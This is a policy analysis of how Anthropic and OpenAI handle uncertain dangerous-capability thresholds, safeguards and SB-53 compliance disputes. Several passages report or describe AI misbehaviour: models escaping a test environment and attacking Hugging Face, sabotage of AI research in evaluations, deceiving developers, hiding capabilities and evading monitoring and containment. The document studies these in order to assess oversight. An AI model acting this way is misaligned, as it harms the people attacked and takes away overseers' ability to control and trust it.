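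As Anthropic did with CBRN-4, OpenAI also had to consider the next threshold up, which it calls Critical. In biology, a model reaches it by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or by completing the whole engineering process without human help. OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction, and Astra scored below the trigger on all of them. It came closest on a task about predicting which variants of a harmless virus shell would assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a trigger of 0.600. OpenAI described the trigger scores as preliminary and said three of them were difficult to set. It still concluded that Astra did not need to be treated as Critical, a firmer answer than it gave about High.

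### Why cybersecurity got an answer and biology did not

OpenAI at first could not rule out that the same model had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and confirmed that it had less than a month later. Testers can check for this kind of ability by having a model try to break into real software on isolated machines. In one such test, OpenAI reported, Astra found and used two previously unknown security flaws.

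OpenAI confirmed a higher threshold, with more burdensome consequences, when it could measure the capability directly. This is evidence against the suspicion that it leaves designations open because it would rather not know. It has no direct test in biology, so it still relies on written questions and occasional laboratory studies.

OpenAI's summaries can hide this difference. In the same system card, the company wrote that it had "determined" that Astra reaches Critical in cybersecurity "and the High level in the Biological and Chemical category". This wording makes both sound like findings, although the biology section describes the High designation only as a precaution.

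OpenAI released its next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that the company rated both as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had used the same word for GPT-6 Astra while it was still unclear whether that model had crossed the threshold, so the rating alone is not evidence that OpenAI confirmed the new models had crossed it.

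The outside testers didn't report a jump that would have settled the question either. SecureBio found "mixed changes relative to earlier models rather than a distinct step change" in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities. Some of the new tests also had little to do with novices. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several, including one where the model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments and another where it runs weeks of simulated laboratory work by itself. OpenAI had no trigger score for the laboratory simulation. It also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to elicit ideas for new biological threats from a version without safeguards, and they reported that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" in creative ways. That is useful evidence about the Critical threshold, but a model that lacks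 original ideas could still help a beginner with a known method.

### Anthropic's finding on a later model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out two days before OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and only vetted users get direct access to Mythos, the less restricted version. Anthropic judged that the model "has CB-1 capabilities", the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It placed the model below CB-2, the threshold for replacing the rare experts whose skills limit the development of new weapons. It made both judgments "with some uncertainty".

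For the purposes of a safety framework, this counts as a confirmed crossing because Anthropic stated that the model has the capability. Its wording was firmer than in April, when it found it hard to be confident whether a model passed the new threshold.

The finding does not show that Anthropic was right about Claude Opus 4, because the newer model came out more than 15 months later. Anthropic may have been right to suspect the earlier model, or it may have added safeguards to a model that would have given novices little real help. The definitions also differ, since CBRN-3 covered deploying a weapon as well as making one, while Anthropic's summary of CB-1 refers only to synthesis.

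Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5, so the finding changed little in practice. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar arrangement two months later, in which the public version has strong biology safeguards and biomedical researchers can apply to use the other version.

### Why trials finish too late

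Hong and colleagues' trial is the most relevant follow-up evidence for the 2025 designations because it tested whether models from the same period helped novices do real laboratory work. Its results were too uncertain to confirm or rule out a meaningful benefit.

A clear answer would require a much larger trial, because so few novices succeed. In the group without AI, 5 of 76 people (6.6%) completed the core sequence. If AI doubled that rate, a trial would need about 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. That is roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, and each participant would need laboratory space, materials and supervision for eight weeks.

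Models change faster than researchers can run such studies. The laboratory work took place in the summer of 2025, and the results appeared in 2026. In between, OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex. Releases have since become even more frequent. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra by 75 days, so an eight-week trial started on the day of the first release would have left 19 days for recruiting participants, analysing the data and writing up the results.

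A late result is still useful if it is positive. If novices had clearly done better with a mid-2025 model, a developer could reasonably assume that its more capable successors would help them too. A negative result would be much weaker evidence about the successors and could rarely clear them, because they might have improved at exactly the steps where the old model failed.

Anthropic gave a similar account in February 2026, when it explained why it was rewriting its policy. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

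### What version 3.0 did to unresolved cases

In the same explanation, Anthropic admitted that its preset capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, reduced how much depended on whether a model had crossed the biology threshold, but did not make that threshold easier to measure.

Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic now splits chemical and biological weapons into "novel" and "non-novel" categories, and promises to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections for models that reach either threshold, whatever its competitors do. It moved many stronger measures into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it will try to promote but does not promise to follow alone. It also removed language implying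 that it would pause development if it could not keep the risk acceptable.

When it is unclear whether a model has crossed the lower threshold, the practical result is much the same as before. But Anthropic turned protections it had called provisional into a standing commitment without ever announcing the result of the testing it had promised.

The change is much greater at the upper threshold. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic could not release a model with ASL-3 protections alone unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below CBRN-4. Williams and Freund report that version 3.0 no longer includes the escalating tiers, and that the promise at the new upper threshold is again "at least" ASL-3. A model that might have crossed the upper threshold therefore no longer automatically needs stronger protections than one that might have crossed the lower threshold. Whether to add them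 is now up to Anthropic, which said in April that it also remained free to pause development whenever it considered that appropriate.

Anthropic's main replacement for the old rule is the Risk Report, which it promised to publish every three to six months. In these reports, the company assesses the overall risk from its models and how much they add to existing risk, and explains why it decided to proceed. This approach suits an unresolved case better than a yes-or-no threshold, because the company can describe how likely it thinks the danger is. It is also harder to enforce, because outsiders could check whether a model in doubt had ASL-3 protections but have no comparable way to check whether Anthropic weighed the risk correctly. Williams and Freund warn that Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework", although they came to view the new policy more favourably after studying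 it.

Three later revisions, all listed by Anthropic, affected the thresholds or the way outsiders can check them:

- Version 3.1, in April, clarified the threshold for AI research.
- Version 3.2, later that month, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and gave it the power to approve the reviewers. This partly addresses the concern about self-grading.
- Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons so that it would "better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on this change.

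The rewrite may also have made it easier for Anthropic to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund describe one of the company's own arguments for the change: the burdensome consequences of declaring a crossing had given it an incentive not to declare one. When Anthropic announced in September that its model had CB-1 capabilities, it had already committed to the matching safeguards, so the announcement created no new obligations. This suggests that the absence of a finding in 2025 is weak evidence that the earlier models were safe, though it does not make the September finding less credible.

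### Claude Opus 4.6 and AI research

On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had to decide a similar question about AI R&D-4, its threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. Crossing it would have required the company to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from a model with misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them.

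Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, although this was becoming harder to rule out. It gave no test scores in the announcement, but referred to the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published a version of the report on Claude Opus 4.6 alongside the determination, so that it would not "rely solely on those assessments".

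The decision is formally consistent with the rule Anthropic had applied to biology, because it can be difficult but still possible to show that a model is below a threshold. Anthropic took responsibility for claiming that Claude Opus 4.6 was below a threshold, which it had declined to do for Claude Opus 4.

The two decisions are hard to reconcile in spirit. The 2025 policy required Anthropic to show that a model was *sufficiently far* below a threshold, but the company announced only that Claude Opus 4.6 "does not cross" the AI R&D-4 threshold. Anthropic had not cleared Claude Opus 4 in biology, even though the model scored just within the limit for acceptable risk. If Anthropic did not want to rely on its assessments of Claude Opus 4.6 alone, the same caution would have suggested treating that model as over AI R&D-4.

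There are reasons to handle the two areas differently. Anthropic's staff use its models for research every day and can see how far they are from replacing a junior colleague, but nobody at the company observes novices trying to build weapons. A subjective judgment about AI research may therefore be better informed than a numerical score from a biology exercise. The safeguards also differ. Those at CBRN-3 are filters and security controls that directly obstruct an attacker, while the main extra requirement at AI R&D-4 was a written argument. Anthropic provided at least part of what that argument would have contained when it published the sabotage report.

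By not making a precautionary designation, Anthropic avoided having to produce an affirmative case that met the policy's standard. If it had made the designation and its case had fallen short, critics could have accused it of a breach. A sabotage report published under a separate promise did not have to meet that standard.

Anthropic never had to determine whether its next model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, because version 3.0 dropped that threshold and the duty to produce an affirmative case. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.1 specified that this means doubling the overall pace of progress in AI capabilities, which is more demanding than doubling researchers' productivity.

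By September 2026 Anthropic sounded more certain, even though the model it was assessing, Claude Mythos 5.1, was more capable. It described the model as "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers" and wrote that the model's effect on the pace of its research was in line with existing trends. It reported that outside tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, were consistent with its assessment. Better evidence may explain some of this confidence, but Anthropic was also measuring the model against a higher threshold than the one it had struggled to rule out in February.

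## Whether a precautionary designation answers an allegation of breach

A critic who accuses a developer of releasing a dangerous model in breach of its framework has to show that the model was over a threshold and that a required safeguard was missing. A precautionary designation removes most of the dispute over the first point, because the developer has already agreed to protect the model as if it were over the threshold. The critic can concede that nobody knows what the model can do and ask only whether the promised safeguards were in place.

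Whether this helps the developer depends on how complete the safeguards are.

| | The model was in fact over the threshold | The model was in fact below it |
|---|---|---|
| Every required safeguard was in place | No breach | No breach |
| A required safeguard was missing | Breach | Breach only if the developer owed the safeguards while in doubt |

If a developer has every required safeguard in place, an allegation of breach fails whatever later tests show. In May 2025 Anthropic could not have shown that Claude Opus 4 was harmless, but because of the precautionary designation it did not have to, as long as its ASL-3 protections met their standard.

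If a safeguard is missing, a precautionary designation leaves the developer worse off, because it can no longer easily reply that the model was never dangerous enough to need it. In 2025, Anthropic could not give that reply at all because it bore the burden of proof, while OpenAI could at least argue that it had volunteered more than it promised.

### Accusations that a designation leaves open

A designation covers one model, from the day its safeguards start working, so critics can still ask about models released without one. OpenAI did not designate o3, which scored much like ChatGPT agent on most tests, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 under ordinary protections on the same day as Claude Opus 4. A designation can even strengthen this kind of complaint, because a company that cannot rule out a capability in one model needs a good explanation of how it ruled out the same capability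 in another with similar scores.

A designation announced on launch day also does not show that the company was meeting its obligations in the weeks before. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires "appropriate security controls" for High models during development, and one of its cybersecurity safeguards applies to large-scale use inside the company. Both obligations can begin well before release.

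Applying one level's safeguards to a model as a precaution also does not answer a claim that the model had reached the next level. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of them was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already treating as High in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...* that, to several experts, the models seemed to have reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether it thought the models had met the Critical definition. That definition is open to dispute. It covers models that can exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and nobody outside the company knew whether the flaws used in the attack were severe enough.

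A designation also cannot answer a complaint about the standard itself. Critics objected to Anthropic's May 2025 amendment on insiders because it narrowed what the company's security had to achieve, and meeting the narrower standard does not answer that objection.

The hardest cases involve promises that take effect when a model "reaches" a level or "has" a capability. If the developer has said only that it cannot rule out the capability, it is unclear whether the promise applies. This problem arose with Claude Opus 4 and a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

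### Claude Opus 4 and the promise to define ASL-4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, a journalist accused the company of abandoning one of its earliest promises. Anthropic had made that promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, where it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and wrote that it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". It also promised that before training an ASL-3 model it would define the capabilities that mark ASL-4, along with "warning sign evaluations", tests to show that a model was getting close to them.

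Anthropic dropped the promise when it rewrote the policy in October 2024, about seven months before the release. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and said the levels now referred to increasingly strict sets of protections. The main list of changes on Anthropic's website did not mention the removal, but a marked-up copy of the policy linked from the same page discussed it.

By May 2025 Anthropic had done part of what it originally promised. It had published CBRN-4, the next weapons threshold up, and tested Claude Opus 4 against it, but it had not published the contents of ASL-4 or the detailed warning-sign tests.

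One reader of the accusation wondered whether the designation gave Anthropic another defence. Anthropic had only treated Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model. If it had not established that the model was one, perhaps Anthropic had never "reached" ASL-3, and even the original promise did not yet apply.

A precautionary designation answers the allegation only if Anthropic reaches ASL-3 when it confirms that a model has the dangerous capability. Two other readings of "reaching ASL-3" are at least as natural. The policy before October 2024 required a buffer between the tested model and the danger level, so its tests were supposed to give a warning before a model reached that level. A company relying on such tests would reach ASL-3 when it got the warning, without waiting for confirmation. And if ASL-3 means a set of protections, as Anthropic now says, the company reached it on 22 May 2025, when it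 announced that Claude Opus 4 had those protections.

The defence also conflicts with the purpose of the promise. That purpose was presumably to ensure that a developer knows what the next level looks like before it has to recognise a model that has reached it. A developer needs this knowledge most when it is unsure of the model's present level. To release Claude Opus 4 at all, Anthropic had to rule out CBRN-4, and it relied largely on the model's similarity to an older one. Well-defined warning signs would have helped it make that judgement.

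If the defence worked, a developer could postpone any duty tied to "reaching" a level by never announcing that it had reached one. Anthropic has published no finding on Claude Opus 4. By the time it announced a finding on a later model, it had removed the escalating tiers from its policy, so it would never have had to keep the promise.

Anthropic did not need the precautionary designation to answer a charge of breach, because the policy in force in May 2025 no longer contained the promise. The fair complaint is that Anthropic withdrew the promise before it became inconvenient and gave the public little notice. The withdrawal came seven months before the release, which is much less suspicious than the eight days between the insider amendment and the release. The designation has no bearing on that complaint.

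### How a designation started a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first launch OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI again lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had this capability but could not rule it out.

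The evidence for High capability was stronger than the biology results of 2025. OpenAI used three sets of tests: professional-level hacking puzzles, flaws in real web applications, and attacks on simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the trigger score on all three. It completed 12 of 15 network scenarios, while its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, completed 8. OpenAI considered passing all three sets necessary for High capability but not sufficient, partly because the simulated networks had no active defenders who might notice an intruder. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of a separate set of multi-stage attacks run by the security company Irregular.

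Treating the model as High was therefore a reasonable response to an unresolved case. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the decision, writing, "If you don't know that it isn't High, then it is High."

Within days, the decision led the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, to claim that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its framework requires at High. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the missing safeguards were meant to protect against misalignment, in this case a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do.

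The Midas Project did not have to prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had dangerous hacking abilities, because OpenAI had already put the model in the High category. It also had little to prove about the safeguards. OpenAI had disclosed that for five months it had monitored its staff's use of such models only after the fact. By its own account, monitoring that could not stop harm as it happened fell short of what a safeguards report on internal use would need. The two sides disagreed about whether OpenAI had been required to have those safeguards at all.

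The precautionary designation made OpenAI easier to accuse. If OpenAI had decided that the evidence fell short of High and released the model without a designation, the Midas Project would first have had to prove that the model had High capability.

### The words "in conjunction with"

For a model with High capability in cybersecurity, OpenAI lists four measures in its Preparedness Framework:

- security controls that meet its High standard;
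- High-standard safeguards against misuse, for external deployment;
- safeguards "meeting High standard against misalignment", for "large-scale internal deployment";
- contributions to better cyberdefence policies and tools.

The misalignment item sets no condition on the model's other capabilities, but OpenAI replied that it applies only to models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to take a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It promised to clarify this in future versions. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy.

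The quoted phrase appears in the framework, but in the neighbouring column, where OpenAI describes the risks. One risk is that cheap, automated attacks will give attackers an advantage over defenders. The other, which OpenAI introduces with "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", is that models could escape its monitoring and containment.

OpenAI's reading has some merit. The measures are listed in a column headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each one addresses a particular risk. The framework also directs staff to begin by identifying how a given deployment could plausibly cause harm. If only an autonomous model could escape its monitors, guarding against escape makes little sense for a model that needs constant direction.

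But OpenAI wrote conditions into the list of measures where it wanted them. It limited the misuse safeguards to external deployment and the misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal use, and it could have added a condition about autonomy in the same place.

The framework also covers the argument OpenAI made. Its table of claims that a safeguards report might make about a misaligned model lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" first. A developer following the framework would write the report, argue in it that the model cannot act alone for long enough to cause severe harm, and ask the Safety Advisory Group to decide whether the argument is good enough. OpenAI instead used the model's supposed lack of autonomy as a reason it didn't need the report.

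The difference matters because the evidence for the argument was thin. OpenAI admitted that it had no "robust evaluations" for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. In figures collected by Mowshowitz, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on the second version of that test, against 64% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 65.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A leading score is an odd basis for confidence that a model cannot work alone for days, though a high score does not prove that it can. A company spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the advisory group, had confirmed the finding.

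OpenAI had other evidence about the risk itself. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely acted covertly. The model also scored 0.88 out of 1 on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research when told to, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo warned that gains like this could reduce confidence in "safety arguments that rely primarily on inability", and OpenAI's argument about autonomy relied mainly on inability. However, the sabotage tasks were short and took place in a closed environment, so they are weak evidence of whether the model could have hidden its sabotage or kept it up over a long project.

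Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me", and Mowshowitz agreed. That slightly overstates the case, because the column's heading and the way OpenAI pairs measures with risks leave some ambiguity. But theirs is the better reading of the clause. A company that first finds its own promise ambiguous when the promise becomes burdensome should not expect outsiders to interpret it in the company's favour.

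### Two standards of doubt in one document

OpenAI treated uncertainty about hacking and autonomy in opposite ways. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having High cyber capability because it could not rule this out. But it left the model out of the autonomy category, writing that it did "not yet have evidence" of that capability.

Mowshowitz argued that the same rule should apply to autonomy, so that even if misalignment safeguards are required only for autonomous models, a company that cannot rule out autonomy should treat the model as autonomous and apply them. The Midas Project similarly argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had already topped rankings for completing long tasks unaided.

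OpenAI would find it hard to defend making precautionary designations in other areas but not for autonomy as consistent. The allegation of breach is weaker, because those designations were voluntary and OpenAI's framework did not require one for autonomy. If OpenAI had been bound by a rule like Anthropic's that also covered autonomy, it would have had to show that the model was not autonomous, and substitute tests like TerminalBench would probably not have been enough.

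A developer that makes precautionary designations at its discretion can choose which safeguards it must apply by being cautious about one ability and not another. In this case, OpenAI accepted the misuse safeguards, which it had spent months building, and declined the misalignment safeguards, which it said were not ready. Nothing published shows that readiness drove the decision, though the result is the same as if it had.

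### Whether "treated as High" means "has High capability"

Another clause in the framework seems at first to show that OpenAI was in breach. Under the entry for long-range autonomy, in a table of abilities that OpenAI studies but does not yet formally track, the company should "require a 'misalignment' safeguards report" if a model "has High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories". The tracked categories are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

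The instruction says "require", which sounds binding, but its column is headed "Potential response", meaning something a company might do, so it is a weak basis for a duty. In the text above the table, OpenAI commits itself to three things in these areas: developing its account of the threats, improving its measurements, and publishing summaries where it can. It does not commit itself to the listed responses. Some of the other responses could not have been requirements already in force. For example, the response to a model's ability to survive and copy itself is to move that ability into the tracked categories, which OpenAI had not yet done.

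It is also unclear whether the row applies to every High model or only to those that also have long-range autonomy. The neighbouring row, on models that undermine their safeguards, refers to "the discovered capability", so OpenAI seems to have been describing what it would do after finding the relevant ability. Read that way, the row supports the company's claim that the report is for models with both High capability and autonomy. The list of measures for High cybersecurity gives critics stronger support than this row does.

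OpenAI said only that GPT-5.3-Codex might have High capability. On a strictly literal reading, a duty that applies when a model "has" High capability does not apply to a model that the company merely treats as High.

OpenAI did not use this defence, which would have undermined its other commitments under the framework. The framework's other duties at High have similar triggers, such as systems that "reach" or "cross" the threshold. If treating a model as High did not count as reaching the threshold, the High safeguards for ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex would have been voluntary, and OpenAI could have removed them at any time without breaking a promise.

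OpenAI's conduct suggests that it treated the precautionary designation like a confirmed one. It wrote that the designation was "activating the associated safeguards" and reported that its advisory group had found the cyber safeguards sufficient, which is the finding the framework requires for a model that has reached High. In the note about ambiguity, it discussed deployments "classified as High capability" without distinguishing precautionary classifications from those based on a finding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), whereas the system card treated the model as High only as a precaution.

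The most sensible reading is that a company that treats a model as High takes on all the duties that apply to a High model until it withdraws the designation. Otherwise "treated as" has no fixed meaning. Anthropic's 2025 policy avoided the problem by requiring the company to "act as though" the model had surpassed the threshold. OpenAI never wrote an equivalent sentence, so this reading is based more on OpenAI's conduct and common sense than on its written policy.

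Read strictly, the row on autonomy covers High capability in *any* tracked category, and OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology since July 2025. If a precautionary designation counts as High capability, OpenAI would have owed a misalignment safeguards report for that model, for GPT-5 three weeks later and for each of their designated successors. It announced no such report with ChatGPT agent. The specific measures it lists for High biology cover only security and misuse, so it evidently did not think a biology designation required anything more.

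Either OpenAI had been in breach for seven months before the Midas Project complained, or the row does not bind OpenAI in the way a strict reading suggests. The second explanation seems more likely, given the heading. However, it does not exempt OpenAI from the separate clause on cybersecurity, which explicitly mentions misalignment safeguards.

### What SB-53 adds

Before California's SB-53 took effect in January 2026, the dispute would have been only about whether a company had kept its word. Nolan explains that the law requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law also bars them from making misleading statements about their compliance.

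A developer can now face a penalty over the meaning of a phrase like "in conjunction with", and it also has to be careful about how it describes a precaution. "We cannot rule it out" is safe to write, because an outsider can hardly show that the company was able to rule something out. "Activating the associated safeguards" is riskier if one of those safeguards is missing. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher contrasts that phrase in the system card's introduction with the admission on page 29 that the internal monitoring fell short. OpenAI can reply that it disclosed the shortfall in the same document, which makes it harder to argue that the company intended to mislead.

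The penalties are small, at most $1 million per violation. Gallagher compares this with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. Mowshowitz, who thought OpenAI had broken the law, wrote that a fine of this size would not have made him delay the model by a day. It probably harms the company more that critics can say it broke the law, which is easier to explain to the public than a dispute over a table.

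Mowshowitz also saw some unfairness here. OpenAI was exposed because it had written relatively demanding commitments and had been honest about not fully meeting them. A company with a vaguer framework, or one that kept quiet about its monitoring, would have given the Midas Project much less basis for an allegation. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, had little sympathy. He argued that a company may choose its own plan and change it whenever it needs to, provided it does not violate the plan or lie about it.

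Both companies now keep the document enforceable under SB-53 separate from the one that contains most of their detailed promises. Gallagher reports that shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to serve as the enforceable document, and that it sets risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework. If either company fails to provide a safeguard that a precautionary designation requires under its older policy, it may break a public promise without breaking the law.

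The change would make the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint harder to bring today. In the new document, OpenAI places models in tiers and promises "appropriate" measures to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Its description of the second cyber tier closely matches the old High threshold, but the tier does not specifically require misalignment safeguards during internal use.

### What became of the complaint

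As of December 2026, no regulator or court is known to have ruled on the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released.

The attack on Hugging Face renewed the argument about autonomy. Johnston told Nolan that the models responsible clearly had long-range autonomy, "so where are the safeguards now". This is a strong point about those models, because if GPT-5.6 Sol was High in cybersecurity and could operate without direction for days, the framework required misalignment safeguards for OpenAI's internal use of it, even on OpenAI's own reading. The attack is much weaker evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, which was released five months earlier.

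In September the Midas Project made a different accusation, reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB-53 at least three times by not assigning the risk tiers described in its new governance framework when it released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied, and described the Preparedness Framework, under which it had assessed all three releases, as the foundation of its approach.

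That reply partly answers the allegation. OpenAI copied much of the wording of its High and Critical thresholds into the second and third tiers for weapons and cyberattacks, so a reader can roughly infer those tiers from the designations. But the Midas Project's main concern was losing control of a model, and no designation corresponds to the tiers for that. OpenAI's hedging may be a better defence. The company promised to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and called most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory".

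California later sued OpenAI on other grounds. The Attorney General announced the suit on 15 November in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB-53. The complaint concerns the attack on Hugging Face, which it describes as lasting about two and a half days and involving hundreds of AI agents. It accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of having "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The court has yet to test these allegations.

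A precautionary designation offers OpenAI little protection here. According to the complaint, the company deliberately leaves out or removes its public models' safeguards when it experiments with new models. Filters that stop a customer from planning a cyberattack do not help when the attacker is a model in the company's own test environment. OpenAI would instead need safeguards against a misaligned model in internal use, the kind the Midas Project had asked about in February. Outsiders cannot tell whether a proper safeguards report on GPT-5.3-Codex would have led OpenAI to contain later models better.

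### Which accusations a designation answers

| Accusation | Does a precautionary designation answer it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model was over the threshold but had only ordinary protections | Yes, if the stronger protections were working at release | Claude Opus 4 |
| A required safeguard was missing | No, and the developer can no longer easily argue that the model did not need it | GPT-5.3-Codex |
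| The safeguards were there but too weak | No | The unpatched attack on GPT-5 at launch |
| An earlier or sibling model should have had the same safeguards | No, and it may strengthen the complaint | o3, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| The safeguards arrived late | Only for the period after they started working | Security controls owed during development |
| The model had reached the next threshold up | No | GPT-5.6 Sol and the attack on Hugging Face |
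| The developer ignored a duty that begins when a model "reaches" or "has" a capability | Possibly, on a literal reading that would also undermine the designation | The promise to define ASL-4 |
| The developer weakened its rules beforehand | No | The insider amendment |
| The developer skipped a required procedure | No | OpenAI's missing risk tiers |
| The developer misled the public | It helps with statements about the model's abilities, but not with statements about safeguards | "Activating the associated safeguards" |

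## Whether thresholds lose meaning when models are only treated as over them

A precautionary designation can help settle whether a developer broke its rules, but most people who hear about one want to know whether the model is dangerous, and the developer has not answered that question. If developers make such designations often enough, the public may stop treating their thresholds as warnings.

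### Warning people and protecting them

When a company sets a danger threshold in advance and then announces that a model has reached it, legislators, health officials and rival developers learn that a predicted danger now exists. If the company applies the same label whenever it is unsure whether a model has reached the threshold, they can conclude only that it hasn't ruled the danger out.

If companies keep applying the label and nobody sees any harm, people will start to ignore it. This may happen even if safeguards prevented the harm, because a dangerous model with good safeguards looks much like a harmless one from the outside. If a developer later confirmed that a model had crossed the threshold, people who had heard similar announcements for years might not take it seriously.

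Earlier warnings about AI and biological weapons met with similar scepticism. *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats Is a Lesson* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, points out that the research organisation RAND largely reversed the tone of its 2023 assessment within a year, and cites an OpenAI study in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild benefit. ITIF concluded that the episode showed the risks of regulating too early. Those warnings came from researchers and were not precautionary designations, but they show how people can use an alarm that seems premature to argue against acting on the next one.

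The discounting can also continue after the evidence for it is out of date. In a July 2025 post, Boaz Barak of OpenAI responded to the view that models only repeat what a search engine would find, writing that this "may have been true in 2024 but is definitely not true today" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*).

The reply to the dilution argument is that thresholds exist to trigger protections before anyone gets hurt. Proof that a model can help a novice build a biological weapon might come only from a long laboratory trial or an attack, and a company that waited for either would leave the model poorly protected in the meantime. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, defended the Claude Opus 4 decision on these grounds in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He told Perrigo that if the company could not rule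 out that the model would help a novice terrorist, it wanted to "bias towards caution".

Bengio and colleagues call the same tension for governments the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Their report makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't favour either course. Acting early should be less risky for a developer than for a legislature, because a company can remove a filter more easily than a parliament can repeal a law. That advantage is smaller in practice, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have lifted the protections it introduced in 2025.

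### An example with 100 models

Suppose developers release 100 models, of which 10 are over a danger threshold. If developers flag only the models they have confirmed are over it, their imperfect tests lead them to flag 6 of the dangerous models and 2 harmless ones. Under a precautionary rule, they flag every model they have doubts about, which includes all 10 dangerous models and 30 harmless ones.

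| Rule | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Share of flags that are right | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for confirmation | 6 | 2 | 75% | 4 |
| Flag when in doubt | 10 | 30 | 25% | 0 |

People who worry about dilution focus on the share of flags that are correct. Under the precautionary rule, three out of four flags are false, and an official who mobilised a response to each one would soon lose credibility. Defenders of precaution focus on the four dangerous models that developers miss while waiting for confirmation, all of which go on sale with ordinary protections.

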